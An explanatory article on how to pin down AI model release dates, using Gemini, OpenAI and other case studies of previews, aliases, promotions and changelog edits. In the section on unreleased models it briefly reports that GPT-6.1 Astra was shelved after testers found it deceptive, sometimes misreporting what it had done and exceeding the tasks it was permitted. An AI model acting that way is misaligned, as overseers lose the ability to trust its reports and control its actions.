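# When was an AI model really released? Checking launch dates, and what wrong dates do to measures of progress

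## Which dates does an AI model have, and which one is its launch?

In everyday use, an AI model is a large trained neural network, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company trains the model, names it and opens it to users through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to the model, usually for a fee based on the amount of text. These steps can be weeks or months apart. A company may describe a model in September, give a few partners access the same week, start selling it in October and never offer it for free. Company blogs, newspapers and research datasets each give one of these dates as the release date, or launch.

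Researchers who measure the speed of AI progress need one date per model because they plot each model's test results against its date. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, plots a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

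The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along a fitted trend. If a model dated 1 January has a horizon of one hour and another dated 1 September has a horizon of four hours, the horizon has doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months. With many models, an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

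Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of models, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, so two models can share a scale even if they were tested on partly different benchmarks. Any estimate of how many points the best ECI score rises per year also depends on the date Epoch assigns to each model.

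### From training to retirement

A model can pass through seven stages, though many models skip one or two of them.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Usual public trace |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The team that built it | Often none; sometimes an executive's remark |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Claims in later marketing |
| Announcement | Possibly nobody outside the company | A dated blog post |
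| Restricted access | People or organisations the developer selects | Partner programmes, press reports |
| Public preview | Anyone eligible who signs up or pays, under a label such as preview, beta or experimental | An entry in the release notes, often a model name with "preview" in it |
| General availability (GA) | Customers who want a finished model that the developer supports for production use | An entry in the release notes, a price list |
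| Retirement | Nobody, or existing customers until a cut-off day | A notice with a shutdown date |

The announcement date is the day the developer first publicly describes the model, whether or not anyone outside can use it. The first public access date is the first day an ordinary member of the public could use the model, free or paid, under any label. It usually falls at the start of the public preview or, for a model without a preview, at general availability (GA). A release lag is the time between two stages of the same model's release. OpenAI's o3 had a lag of about four months from announcement to public access.

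Outsiders can rarely date the earliest stages. 9to5Google (2026) quoted Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying in July 2026, "We are now training Gemini 4". This shows only that training had not ended by then, and even that is uncertain for any particular model, because Google went on to release several under the Gemini 4 name. Internal use tends to become public afterwards. When Google opened one of those models to customers in October, Digital Trends reported the company's claims that the model had raised AI-written code submissions inside Google by more than 35% and cut rollbacks (reversals of faulty changes) by nearly a third. These claims are decent evidence that staff used the model, but they don't show when staff started using it.

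The middle stages are better documented, because paying customers need to know what they can build on. Google keeps a dated log of changes to its Gemini API, and the order of events varies a good deal between models. Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a preview on 3 March 2026 and moved it to general availability (GA) 65 days later, on 7 May. Gemini 3.7 Flash went straight to GA on 13 August. Gemini 3 Pro never reached GA. Google launched a preview of it in November 2025, called it state-of-the-art, and shut it down on 9 March 2026 in favour of a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Google's *Gemini deprecations*, a list of models with their release and shutdown dates, the only finished model with the Gemini 3 Pro name is an image generator. Dating models strictly by GA would therefore leave out Gemini 3 Pro.

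In a promotion, a developer changes only a model's label, usually from preview to GA, and leaves the model as it was. The label alone doesn't show whether the model changed too, which matters for models like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had several dated previews before its GA date.

A model's retirement also has more than one date. Google defines a deprecation as the announcement that it no longer supports a model and will soon shut it down, and a shutdown as the point when the model is completely off and its endpoint (the address that receives requests) is gone. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to businesses, calls a model "retired" after its retirement date and warns that requests to it will fail. In a newer version of the page, Google Cloud tells customers to expect a 404 error, the standard code for "not found".

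A retired model's name often keeps working. On 8 October 2026, Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash and began automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a program that asks for the old model gets an answer from a different one.

### Model IDs, snapshots and aliases

That substitution is possible because a model's name is separate from the model itself. A model ID is the exact string a programmer writes in a request to choose a model. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date or number in its ID. An alias is a name that the developer can point at a different snapshot without the user changing anything.

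Google Cloud lists two finished snapshots of Gemini 1.5 Pro: `gemini-1.5-pro-001`, released on 24 May 2024, and `gemini-1.5-pro-002`, released on 24 September 2024. The shorter name `gemini-1.5-pro` is an alias, and Google says such aliases always point to the latest stable version. An application that had used the short name since June 2024 would therefore have switched snapshots in September without any change to its code. Even without counting previews, Gemini 1.5 Pro has two defensible launch dates, four months apart. A benchmark score recorded under the short name belongs to whichever snapshot the alias pointed to on the day of the test.

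A name that looks like a fixed version can also become an alias later. When Google shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview in March 2026, it redirected the ID `gemini-3-pro-preview` to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. This does not fit Google's own definition of a shutdown very well. Anyone who used the correct ID to test Gemini 3 Pro in April 2026 would have tested its successor instead.

### What "preview" and "generally available" promise

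Google Cloud uses the same release stages for all its products. Customers may try a preview, normally without the support and uptime commitments of a finished product. A generally available (GA) product is ready for production use, meaning that a business can run its own services on it. For Gemini models, Google also uses the word "stable". Google Cloud defines a stable model as a publicly released version that is available and supported for production use, typically with a retirement date already set. Google treats "stable" and "GA" as synonyms in its list of deprecations.

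These are promises about support, and they indicate much less about who can get access. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a "Public Preview" of a DeepSeek model, but also a "Limited Preview" of a software tool that customers must request through a form. Access can be just as limited at GA. In October 2026 Google declared a cybersecurity version of one of its models generally available "behind the Fairwind Program allowlist", meaning only to organisations it had already approved. The model was finished and supported, but nearly everyone was unable to use it. In the terms of the table above, it had reached GA while still under restricted access.

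The stage label also comes from the platform selling the model, which may not be its developer. Google Cloud's notes list xAI's Grok 4.7 as a preview on 30 September 2026 and as generally available (GA) on 27 October. Those dates record when Google was prepared to support the model on its platform, and xAI's own release of Grok 4.7 is a separate event with its own date. Google added Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October with no stage label, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November as GA.

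OpenAI and Anthropic apply stage labels less uniformly than Google does. OpenAI has used "preview" in a model's name, as in o1-preview, which came out in September 2024, about three months before the full o1. It has also used "research preview" as a description, as with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which subscribers and API customers could use immediately. Anthropic has released most Claude models without a preview stage (Claude Mythos Preview is an exception, in name at least) and uses "beta" mainly for features, such as the ability to operate a computer.

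For years Anthropic also put the snapshot date in its model IDs. The ID for Claude Sonnet 4 contains the date 14 May 2025, but Anthropic released the model on 22 May.

Labels alone are therefore not enough to compare launch dates across the three companies. A Google preview, an OpenAI research preview and an unlabelled Anthropic release may all be open to the paying public on their first day, but a dataset that dates launches by the words "generally available" would treat them differently for no good reason. The first public access date avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the label.

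### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from announcement to scheduled withdrawal in under eleven weeks, and reporters disagreed about which day in that span was its launch.

Google's chief AI architect announced the model on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describing it as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The only outsiders with access were in the Fairwind programme, which gives approved cyber-defence teams early access to Google's models. Business Today warned that this was not a general release. Google had set no date for one, and had said only that paying API customers and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, would get access first.

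Even the start of restricted access is slightly uncertain. According to Business Today, the Fairwind partners got access when the model was announced, but Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* says they got it "earlier this month", which would mean October. The announcement and the first outside use may have fallen on different days, or Engadget may have given an approximate date.

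On 13 October Google opened the model to paying customers. It listed `gemini-4-argon` in its API log as generally available (GA), with no earlier preview entry, so Argon skipped the public preview. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) reports that subscribers to its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans also got access. According to Engadget, those plans cost $20 and at least $100 a month in the United States. Anyone with a payment card in a supported country could use the model. The first public access date is therefore 13 October, thirteen days after the announcement date.

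The labels were inconsistent even on that day. Google Cloud listed Argon as generally available on its main platform but as a preview inside CodeMender, its tool for finding and repairing security flaws in software. The web page for Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026) was titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but Digital Trends pointed out that free users of the Gemini app still had no access.

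Press accounts then disagreed about the launch date. Digital Trends placed the launch at the end of September and described October as Google "finally opening the gates". Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), posted on 13 October, carried a Reuters report that Google had released the model "on Wednesday", but 13 October was a Tuesday. The slip is probably harmless, but 30 September, the date of the announcement, was a Wednesday, so a reader working out the launch date from the weekday could easily arrive at the announcement date instead.

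Reports of Argon's removal from the Gemini app disagree about how long the model had been available, mostly because they count from different launches. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reported that Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and that it replaced Argon in the app's model menu. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) said Argon had lasted seven weeks, which is exactly the span from 30 September. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), a German post from the same week, said four weeks. The post clearly counts from the October opening, though the span from 13 October is actually just over five weeks.

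(Neon's own date wobbles too. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* has the launch on Thursday, 19 November. Mint is an Indian newspaper, and in November India's clocks are 13.5 hours ahead of California's, so an announcement made in California after 10:30 in the morning on the 18th would already fall on the 19th in India. That may account for the extra day.)

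Argon seems to have no launch date for free users, because they apparently never got it. None of the Google notices or press reports on Argon from October to early December 2026 mentions free access. Mint reported that its replacement, Neon, went to paying subscribers. Google put the smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the free tier of its API on 12 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's log.

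Argon's end date is also hard to pin down, because it left the app's menu before it left the API. In November, GoogleWatchBlog declared it no longer available and suggested that it was the shortest-lived AI model on record, but on 16 November Google Cloud still listed `gemini-4-argon` among the models it supported for a new discounted service. Google announced the deprecation on 1 December, according to Releasebot's copy of the log, and it took effect on 15 December. From that day, requests for `gemini-4-argon` go to Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model that Google had released on 10 November. Argon lasted 63 days from GA to that rerouting. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted 56 days by the same count, so it holds the record, at least on the API.

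Carbon was also released in stages. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that selected cybersecurity experts got access first, followed by AI Ultra subscribers and paying API customers. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan, who had received Argon on its first public day, were not included. When a release is staged like this, "available to subscribers" is too vague to establish a date unless the plan is named.

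The Argon model that Google announced on 30 September may differ from the one it later released more widely. Digital Trends reported that Google kept testing between the announcement and the wider release. On 13 October, Google Cloud listed two IDs, the ordinary `gemini-4-argon` and the cybersecurity version for Fairwind members. It is not publicly known whether partners who had access before then used either of these exact snapshots or an earlier one. If the model changed during those two weeks, 30 September is only the date Google described it, and the model that customers later bought and testers later scored is newer.

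A launch date is therefore ambiguous unless its author states which event it marks, for whom, and for which snapshot. "Argon launched on 30 September" is correct if it refers to the announcement, but wrong if it refers to when customers could buy access. "Google made `gemini-4-argon` generally available on 13 October 2026 to paying API customers" is clumsier, but readers can check it against Google's log.

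## In what ways does an existing model come to look new?

After releasing a model, developers publish new posts about it when they declare it finished, open it to free users or add it to another cloud service. A reader who missed the earlier posts can easily mistake the latest one for the launch. Websites that republish old news under a new date make this mistake even easier.

Anonymous tests cause a different problem, because the public may use a model before learning its name. Other models are given a planned release month but never come out.

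### Promotion: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released three snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, between March and June 2025. Over the same twelve weeks, it changed the model's label from experimental to preview to stable. The snapshots and labels changed on different days, so five dates could be taken as the model's launch date.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | Model ID | New snapshot? |
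|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as experimental | `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25` | Yes |
| 4 April | Changed the label to preview and began charging | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | No |
| 6 May | Released a revision | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` | Yes |
| 5 June | Released a second revision | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05` | Yes |
| 17 June | Changed the label to stable | `gemini-2.5-pro` | No |

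*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) announced the model on 25 March. People could first use it the same day, either in Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, or in the Gemini app if they paid for the Gemini Advanced plan.

Ten days later Google moved the model to public preview to make it available to more developers, according to its *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025) reported that developers had until then been limited to 25 requests a day and five a minute. Customers on the top paid tier could now send up to 2,000 a minute with no daily limit. The programmer Simon Willison listed limits of 150 a minute and 1,000 a day for customers who had just set up billing. He also pointed out that the model was still free under its experimental ID. Both IDs end in 03-25,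 the date of the March snapshot, so Google was offering one model under two labels, one free and one paid.

The first real revision came on 6 May. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) promised that the model would be better at building web pages and editing code, and would make fewer errors in function calling, which lets a model use outside software. He added that the March preview ID now pointed to the May version, so a benchmark score recorded under `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` on 10 May belongs to the May snapshot. The free experimental ID may have kept serving the March snapshot for longer, since Google mentions no redirect for it in the API log and did not shut it down until 26 June.

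On 5 June Google released the second revision and reported that the model had gained 24 points on LMArena. LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a 24-point lead, voters would prefer the June snapshot to the May one about 53% of the time. On a companion leaderboard for web development, the model gained 35 points, which corresponds to about 55%.

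These gains are modest, and the snapshots didn't improve at everything. 9to5Google (2025) reported that some users had noticed declines outside coding, especially compared with the March version, and that Google had tried to correct this in June by improving the model's style and structure. The three snapshots differ enough that a score for one shouldn't be used for another.

On 17 June, Google only promoted an existing preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a stable release. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, described the model as generally available with "no changes from the 06-05 preview". Google had said on 5 June that this version would become the stable one within a couple of weeks, but the promotion still produced headlines. Snyder, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash are stable and hitting the Gemini app*, told readers that they could "now use public versions" of the models. He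 mentioned the earlier previews, but someone skimming the article could conclude that the public had been waiting until 17 June. Google had begun putting the same snapshot into the app twelve days earlier.

Google Cloud's lifecycle table gives 17 June 2025 as the only release date for `gemini-2.5-pro`, which is correct for the stable version. But the public could first use Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, so a dataset that copies the June date as the model's launch is 84 days late. The version that most people later tested under the stable name dates from 5 June. An analyst can just as easily make the opposite mistake by testing `gemini-2.5-pro` and plotting the score at 25 March, which dates that version 72 days too early.

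A price change on promotion day can make a model look newer than it is. Google promoted the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 June too, unchanged from its 20 May preview. But it doubled the input price from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and cut the output price from $3.50 to $2.50. Someone who tracked only prices might have guessed that Google had swapped in a different model.

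However, a move to GA isn't always a promotion. Google released a preview of Gemini Omni Flash, a video model, on 30 June 2026, and what it called the GA version on 27 August. The GA version could extend existing videos and produce them at higher resolutions, and its ID had gained a version number, 1.1. The GA version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025, produced only text, although the experimental model of December 2024 could also produce images and speech. It isn't clear from the log whether Google had also changed the underlying network.

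The only reliable sign of a promotion is a statement from the developer that nothing changed, and Google doesn't always make one. It released Gemini 3 Pro Image as a preview on 20 November 2025 and made it generally available (GA) 189 days later, on 28 May 2026, but didn't state in the log whether the model had changed. If it hadn't, dating the model by GA would put its release more than six months late; otherwise, the May version should have its own date.

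### A new cloud, country or group of users

An existing model can also look new when its developer makes it available to more people without changing the model or its label. Google added Veo 3.1 Lite, a low-cost video generator, to the Gemini API on 31 March 2026. Two days later, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* listed it as "available in public preview" on Vertex AI, the company's AI platform for businesses, and called the entry a "release". The entry doesn't indicate that developers could already use the model elsewhere. A reader who follows only Google Cloud would date the model to 2 April, when it reached Vertex AI, instead of 31 March.

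A two-day gap hardly matters for most purposes, but the gap between Google's two platforms can be much longer, and neither platform is consistently first. The table shows when each platform offered the finished version of four models under the same ID.

| Model ID | Gemini API | Google Cloud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `imagen-3.0-generate-002` | 6 February 2025 | 29 January 2025 | Google Cloud 8 days earlier |
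| `veo-2.0-generate-001` | 9 April 2025 | 27 May 2025 | Gemini API 48 days earlier |
| `gemini-embedding-001` | 14 July 2025 | 20 May 2025 | Google Cloud 55 days earlier |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | 17 June 2025 | 17 June 2025 | None |

The same thing happened with the early versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) dates the experimental model to 28 March, three days later than the API log, and the paid preview to 9 April, five days later. Counting these dates, a single snapshot has four official release dates, all from Google.

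Ordinary users may get a model later than its first release. In the Gemini app, only subscribers got Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. Google opened it to everyone else the following weekend, with tighter limits, according to Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available*. The article made clear that the model had come out the week before. News reports don't always make clear who has access. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* opens by saying that Google "has launched" Gemini 4 Argon, when only members of the Fairwind programme had access.

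An existing model can also look new when it becomes available in another region. Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available two weeks before it added Kosovo, Greenland and the Faroe Islands to the regions where it supports AI Studio and the Gemini API on 19 February 2025, so a developer in Greenland could correctly say that the model arrived there on the 19th.

In all these cases, an earlier entry for the same model ID elsewhere shows that the model isn't new. The earliest matching entry open to ordinary customers gives the model's first public access date. Later dates are useful for studying how quickly models spread, but they shouldn't replace the first one.

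Access to a model can also shrink. On 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but said the models weren't deprecated. A new user who couldn't get access that autumn might reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that Google had retired them.

### Anonymous testing

Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under invented names. Visitors vote on the answers without knowing which company made the model, so the developer learns how people rate it before putting its own name on it. People notice the unfamiliar name and start rumours about a new model. When the developer later announces the model under its real name, it can look like a second model.

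The best-known case began in late April 2024, when a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site, followed in early May by two more with similar names. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May. That day William Fedus, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted that the company had been testing a version of GPT-4o on the site as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". He named only one of the two May models and called it "a version" of GPT-4o, so his post doesn't establish that the original gpt2-chatbot was the same snapshot, or that either model was exactly what OpenAI released.

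Google has gone further and adopted a test name, which makes the link between test name and product about as certain as it could be. In August 2025 an image model called "nano-banana" became popular on LMArena, and on 26 August Google released it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, "aka nano-banana". By November Google had called a later model "the next iteration to the Nano Banana model" in the API log, and in October 2026 it released one with the ID `gemini-nano-banana-2.1`.

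Usually the evidence is less direct. When Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, he wrote that it "debuts at #1 on LMArena". A model needs votes to be ranked, so visitors had almost certainly been judging its answers before that day, presumably under another name. Google also published new leaderboard scores on the days it released the May and June revisions. A ranking on announcement day is a good sign of earlier anonymous testing, though it doesn't show what name the model was tested under or when testing began.

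OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one API, also hosts unidentified models under code names. One of these, Quasar Alpha, appeared in early April 2025 and was free to use. After OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, OpenRouter said that Quasar Alpha had been an early version of it. OpenRouter is in a good position to know, but it is not the model's developer.

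Google has publicly released models with almost no name. It added `gemini-exp-1114` to its API on 14 November 2024 and `gemini-exp-1121` a week later, describing both only as experimental Gemini models. Anyone with API access could try them, but Google never links them to a numbered generation of Gemini in its log.

An anonymous test on Arena probably shouldn't count as the first public access date, because visitors can't choose the unnamed model, meet it only by chance, and may not find out afterwards what it was. OpenRouter is a harder case. Anyone could select Quasar Alpha from the menu and use it for real work, which is public access in practice, but they were using an early version. The safest course is to record the test date separately, and to move the first public access date to that earlier date only if the developer confirms that the public could choose the same snapshot it later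 released.

A model can appear on Arena and never be released. In July 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro briefly appeared there under its own name, according to *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The evidence is a screenshot from one user, who said he managed a single test before the model vanished after 30 minutes. Even if the screenshot is genuine, such a brief appearance on a testing site is hardly a launch, and Google never released the model.

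### Models that never reached the public

Sundar Pichai said at Google's developer conference in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it did not. In August, IT之家 relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved the model internally. On 30 September, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company no longer planned to release it, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

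A list compiled in May from Pichai's promise could therefore still show Gemini 3.5 Pro as a June 2026 release. Checking the name isn't enough to catch the error, because Google did release Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 21 July. The full log is more helpful, because up to 13 October it contains no entry for Gemini 3.5 Pro and no model ID that a customer could have used.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the plan. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal testers found that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain,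 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI seems to have first described GPT-6.1 Astra publicly to explain why it would not release the model. If so, it announced and cancelled the model on the same day, which makes the announcement date a little odd.

Here too, a sibling model adds to the confusion. The day after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on its own at DevDay, its developer conference (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). "GPT-6.1, released 29 September 2026" is therefore true only of Sol. OpenAI then skipped a number and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. An analyst who assumed that GPT-6.1 Astra came out in October would count three Astra models in under eleven weeks, when OpenAI released only two.

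GPT-6.2 Astra should be dated to 17 November, even if it is closely related to the September version that OpenAI shelved, because OpenAI had judged that version unfit for release. There is also little evidence that the two are the same model. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI had scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards, and described GPT-6.2 Astra as a new version. It did not report whether OpenAI had retrained the shelved model or started again from an older one.

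### Why developers release models in stages

Companies have ordinary reasons, besides publicity, for announcing the same model several times. Safety testing led OpenAI to cancel its flagship GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its own conference, a decision with little apparent promotional benefit. Before opening Gemini 4 Argon to customers, Google told Reuters that it was taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on cybersecurity requests, which Riley reported would also block some legitimate research. Opening such a model gradually gives a developer time to find out whether the safeguards work.

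Google said it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users in September 2026 because its computing capacity was limited. The cap of 25 requests a day on the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had a similar purpose, although Google didn't say so when it announced the model.

Many models are moved from preview to stable release because of support contracts. Google Cloud offered the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview "as is" and warned that support might be limited, and a bank or hospital may be unable to build a service on those terms. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick wrote that Google was making the June snapshot stable so that more customers could use it in production. The stable release on 17 June mattered to those customers, even though the model was already twelve days old.

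A preview also brings in feedback. Kilpatrick presented the May improvements to function calling as a response to developers' complaints, and Willison noted that Google used data from the free version, but not the paid one, to improve its products.

Publicity may also have been a motive. Google published five posts about three snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each was a chance for press coverage. It called the May revision the "I/O edition", after its annual conference, and released it a couple of weeks early. Kilpatrick said this was because developers had responded well to the model and Google wanted them to have the update sooner, but Google could easily have had both motives.

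SemiAnalysis suggested in August 2026 that Google might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap left by Gemini 3.5 Pro. Seven weeks later, Google announced a Gemini 4 model without a public release date. The announcement fits that prediction, but it is also what one would expect if Google was still testing the model with partners. Telling the two explanations apart would require internal documents or a statement from Google.

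The date to record is the same whatever the motive.

| Pattern | Sign | Date to record |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | The developer states that nothing changed from an earlier snapshot | The earlier snapshot's first public access date, with the GA date kept separately. For the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro: 5 June 2025, GA 17 June |
| Revision under the same product name | A new date or number in the model ID, and a description of what changed | The new snapshot's own first public access date. For the first revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro: 6 May 2025 |
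| Wider access | An earlier entry for the same model on another platform, in another country or for another group of users | The earliest first public access date on any platform. For Veo 3.1 Lite: 31 March 2026 |
| Anonymous testing | An Arena ranking on announcement day, or a statement from the developer that links the test name to the model | The first public access date under the real name, with the test noted separately. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: 26 August 2025 |
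| Planned but never released | No model ID or log entry after the planned date, or a statement that the developer has cancelled the release | No release date, only the announcement and cancellation. For GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled 28 September 2026 |

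## How do you establish when a model was released?

You can date a release by starting with what the developer published at the time, then looking for a second record that the developer couldn't have changed since. Six steps are enough for most models.

1. Write down the exact model ID, such as `gemini-3-pro-preview`. The product name "Gemini 3 Pro" is too loose, because Google also sells an image generator called Gemini 3 Pro Image.
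2. List the events that someone could call the release: the announcement, restricted access, the public preview, GA, and the model's arrival on other platforms.
3. Find a first-hand record of each event, written by the company that made the model or sold access to it.
4. Look for an earlier trace of the same ID, such as an archived page or a report from someone who had used the model.
5. If two dates conflict, check whether they belong to different events. If they belong to the same event, prefer the record that someone with control over access wrote closest to the day.
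6. Record the date together with the event, the source and the day you read the source.

Many records limit when a model could have been released without giving the exact date. If a customer used the model on 5 May, it was released no later than 5 May. If the developer's full model list didn't include it on 3 May, it was probably released after that. Two limits a day or two apart are nearly as good as a dated announcement, and they don't depend on the developer's memory.

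### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks evidence for the first public access date of a model that a company sells through an API, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog entry, with an archived copy from the time | Customers could use this model ID, under this label | The entry may have appeared a few days after the date it bears |
| Changelog entry alone | The same, if nobody has edited the entry | The developer can rewrite it without notice |
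| Announcement | The developer had described the model by that day | Access may start later, or only for partners |
| Release date from the developer's model-list API | The date the developer has on file | Unknown dates may have a default value |
| Lifecycle table | The ID existed, and had this label when someone last updated the table | Dates copied from the wrong model; planned dates that later move |
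| Press report | Who had access, according to the reporter | "Launched" can mean any stage |
| System card | The developer had finished enough testing to describe the model | It can come out months after the model |
| Date in the model ID | Roughly when the developer fixed the snapshot | It is often days or weeks before release |
| Model directory with no stated source | Nothing by itself | It looks as precise as a real record |

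The order of sources changes for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Uploading the files may itself be the release, so the file repository belongs near the top of the list.

### Announcements and changelogs

An announcement is good evidence of access only if it includes details of how to get the model. A price, a model ID or a working link is much better evidence than the phrase "rolling out soon", which Google used for Argon two weeks before customers could buy it. Changelog entries are usually stronger evidence than announcements, because a developer writes them for programmers who will try the model ID that day.

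But developers also edit changelogs. Google released Lyria 3.5, a music generator, on 3 September 2026. In a copy of the API log whose newest entry is from that day, Google described the model as being "in public preview". In an October copy, the entry has the same date, but Google had changed the description to "generally available (GA)". Google did not note the change in the entry.

Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an outside tracker of changes to Google's documentation, lists the change of label at 12:02 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) on 15 September. The previous entry is from 18:02 the evening before, so Google probably made the edit within those 18 hours. On 16 September, Google also changed the model's label from preview to stable in its documentation.

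Google may have promoted Lyria 3.5 from preview to general availability (GA) in mid-September and rewritten the old log entry instead of adding a new one, or it may have corrected a label that was wrong from the start. Promotion seems more likely to me, because the model's own page also had the preview label when Google added it on 4 September. Either way, the public first had access on 3 September, but anyone who takes the GA date from today's log could be twelve days early.

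A second edit concerns the alias `gemini-flash-latest`. In its entry for 19 May 2026, Google writes that Gemini 3.5 Flash is "now the model behind" the alias. Tech Dev Notes lists that remark as an addition of 26 June, so the alias may have switched more than five weeks after the entry's date. Until the switch, it pointed to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Someone who tested `gemini-flash-latest` on 1 June can't tell from the log which model produced the score.

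Entries can also appear late. Google dates its limit on new users of the Gemini 2.5 models to 18 September 2026, but the tracker Tech Dev Notes doesn't show the change until 22 September, though it lists unrelated changes on the 18th and 20th. Google probably published the note a few days late and gave it the earlier date, but the tracker may have missed it at first.

### Archived copies and trackers

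An archived copy is the best protection against silent edits. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves web pages and puts the time of each capture, in UTC, into the copy's address. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) takes OpenAI's early GPT-4 prices from a copy with the number 20230416151950 in its address, meaning 16 April 2023 at 15:19:50. The copy proves that OpenAI was showing those prices by then, but not when it first posted them. Only an earlier copy without the prices could establish the earliest possible date.

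Some trackers also save whole pages. Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes* (2026) is a copy of Google's API log saved on 26 June, when the newest entry was from 24 June. With a series of copies, a reader can find the last one without a given model and the first one that includes it.

The date a tracker first detected an item is only the latest date the item could have been published. Releasebot handles this well by showing the source's date as well as its own. Google's notice about withdrawing Argon, for example, has a source date of 1 December 2026 and a detection date of 3 December, so a dataset that kept only the detection date would be two days late.

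### Lifecycle tables

Lifecycle tables are convenient because they list every model's release and shutdown dates on one page. Most release dates in the June 2026 copy of Google's table match the company's API log, but several don't.

| Model ID | Lifecycle table | API log | Error in the table, if the log is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gemini-2.5-flash-image-preview` | 7 May 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 111 days early |
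| `imagen-4.0-generate-001` | 24 June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 51 days early |
| `gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview` | 11 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 15 days early |
| `veo-3.0-generate-preview` | 31 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 14 days late |
| `embedding-001` | 9 April 2024 | 13 December 2023 | 118 days late |

In four of these rows, the doubtful date is the release date of a related model. Google released an older image preview on 7 May 2025, the Imagen 4 preview on 24 June, a faster version of Veo 3 on 31 July, and a newer embedding model on 9 April 2024. Someone at Google may have copied dates between neighbouring rows. Errors like these are hard to spot because each date is a real release date for a different model ID.

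The log's date for the first row, 26 August, is almost certainly right, because that is the day Google revealed that "nano-banana" was its model. For the smaller gaps, a careful analyst would look for the announcement before choosing a date.

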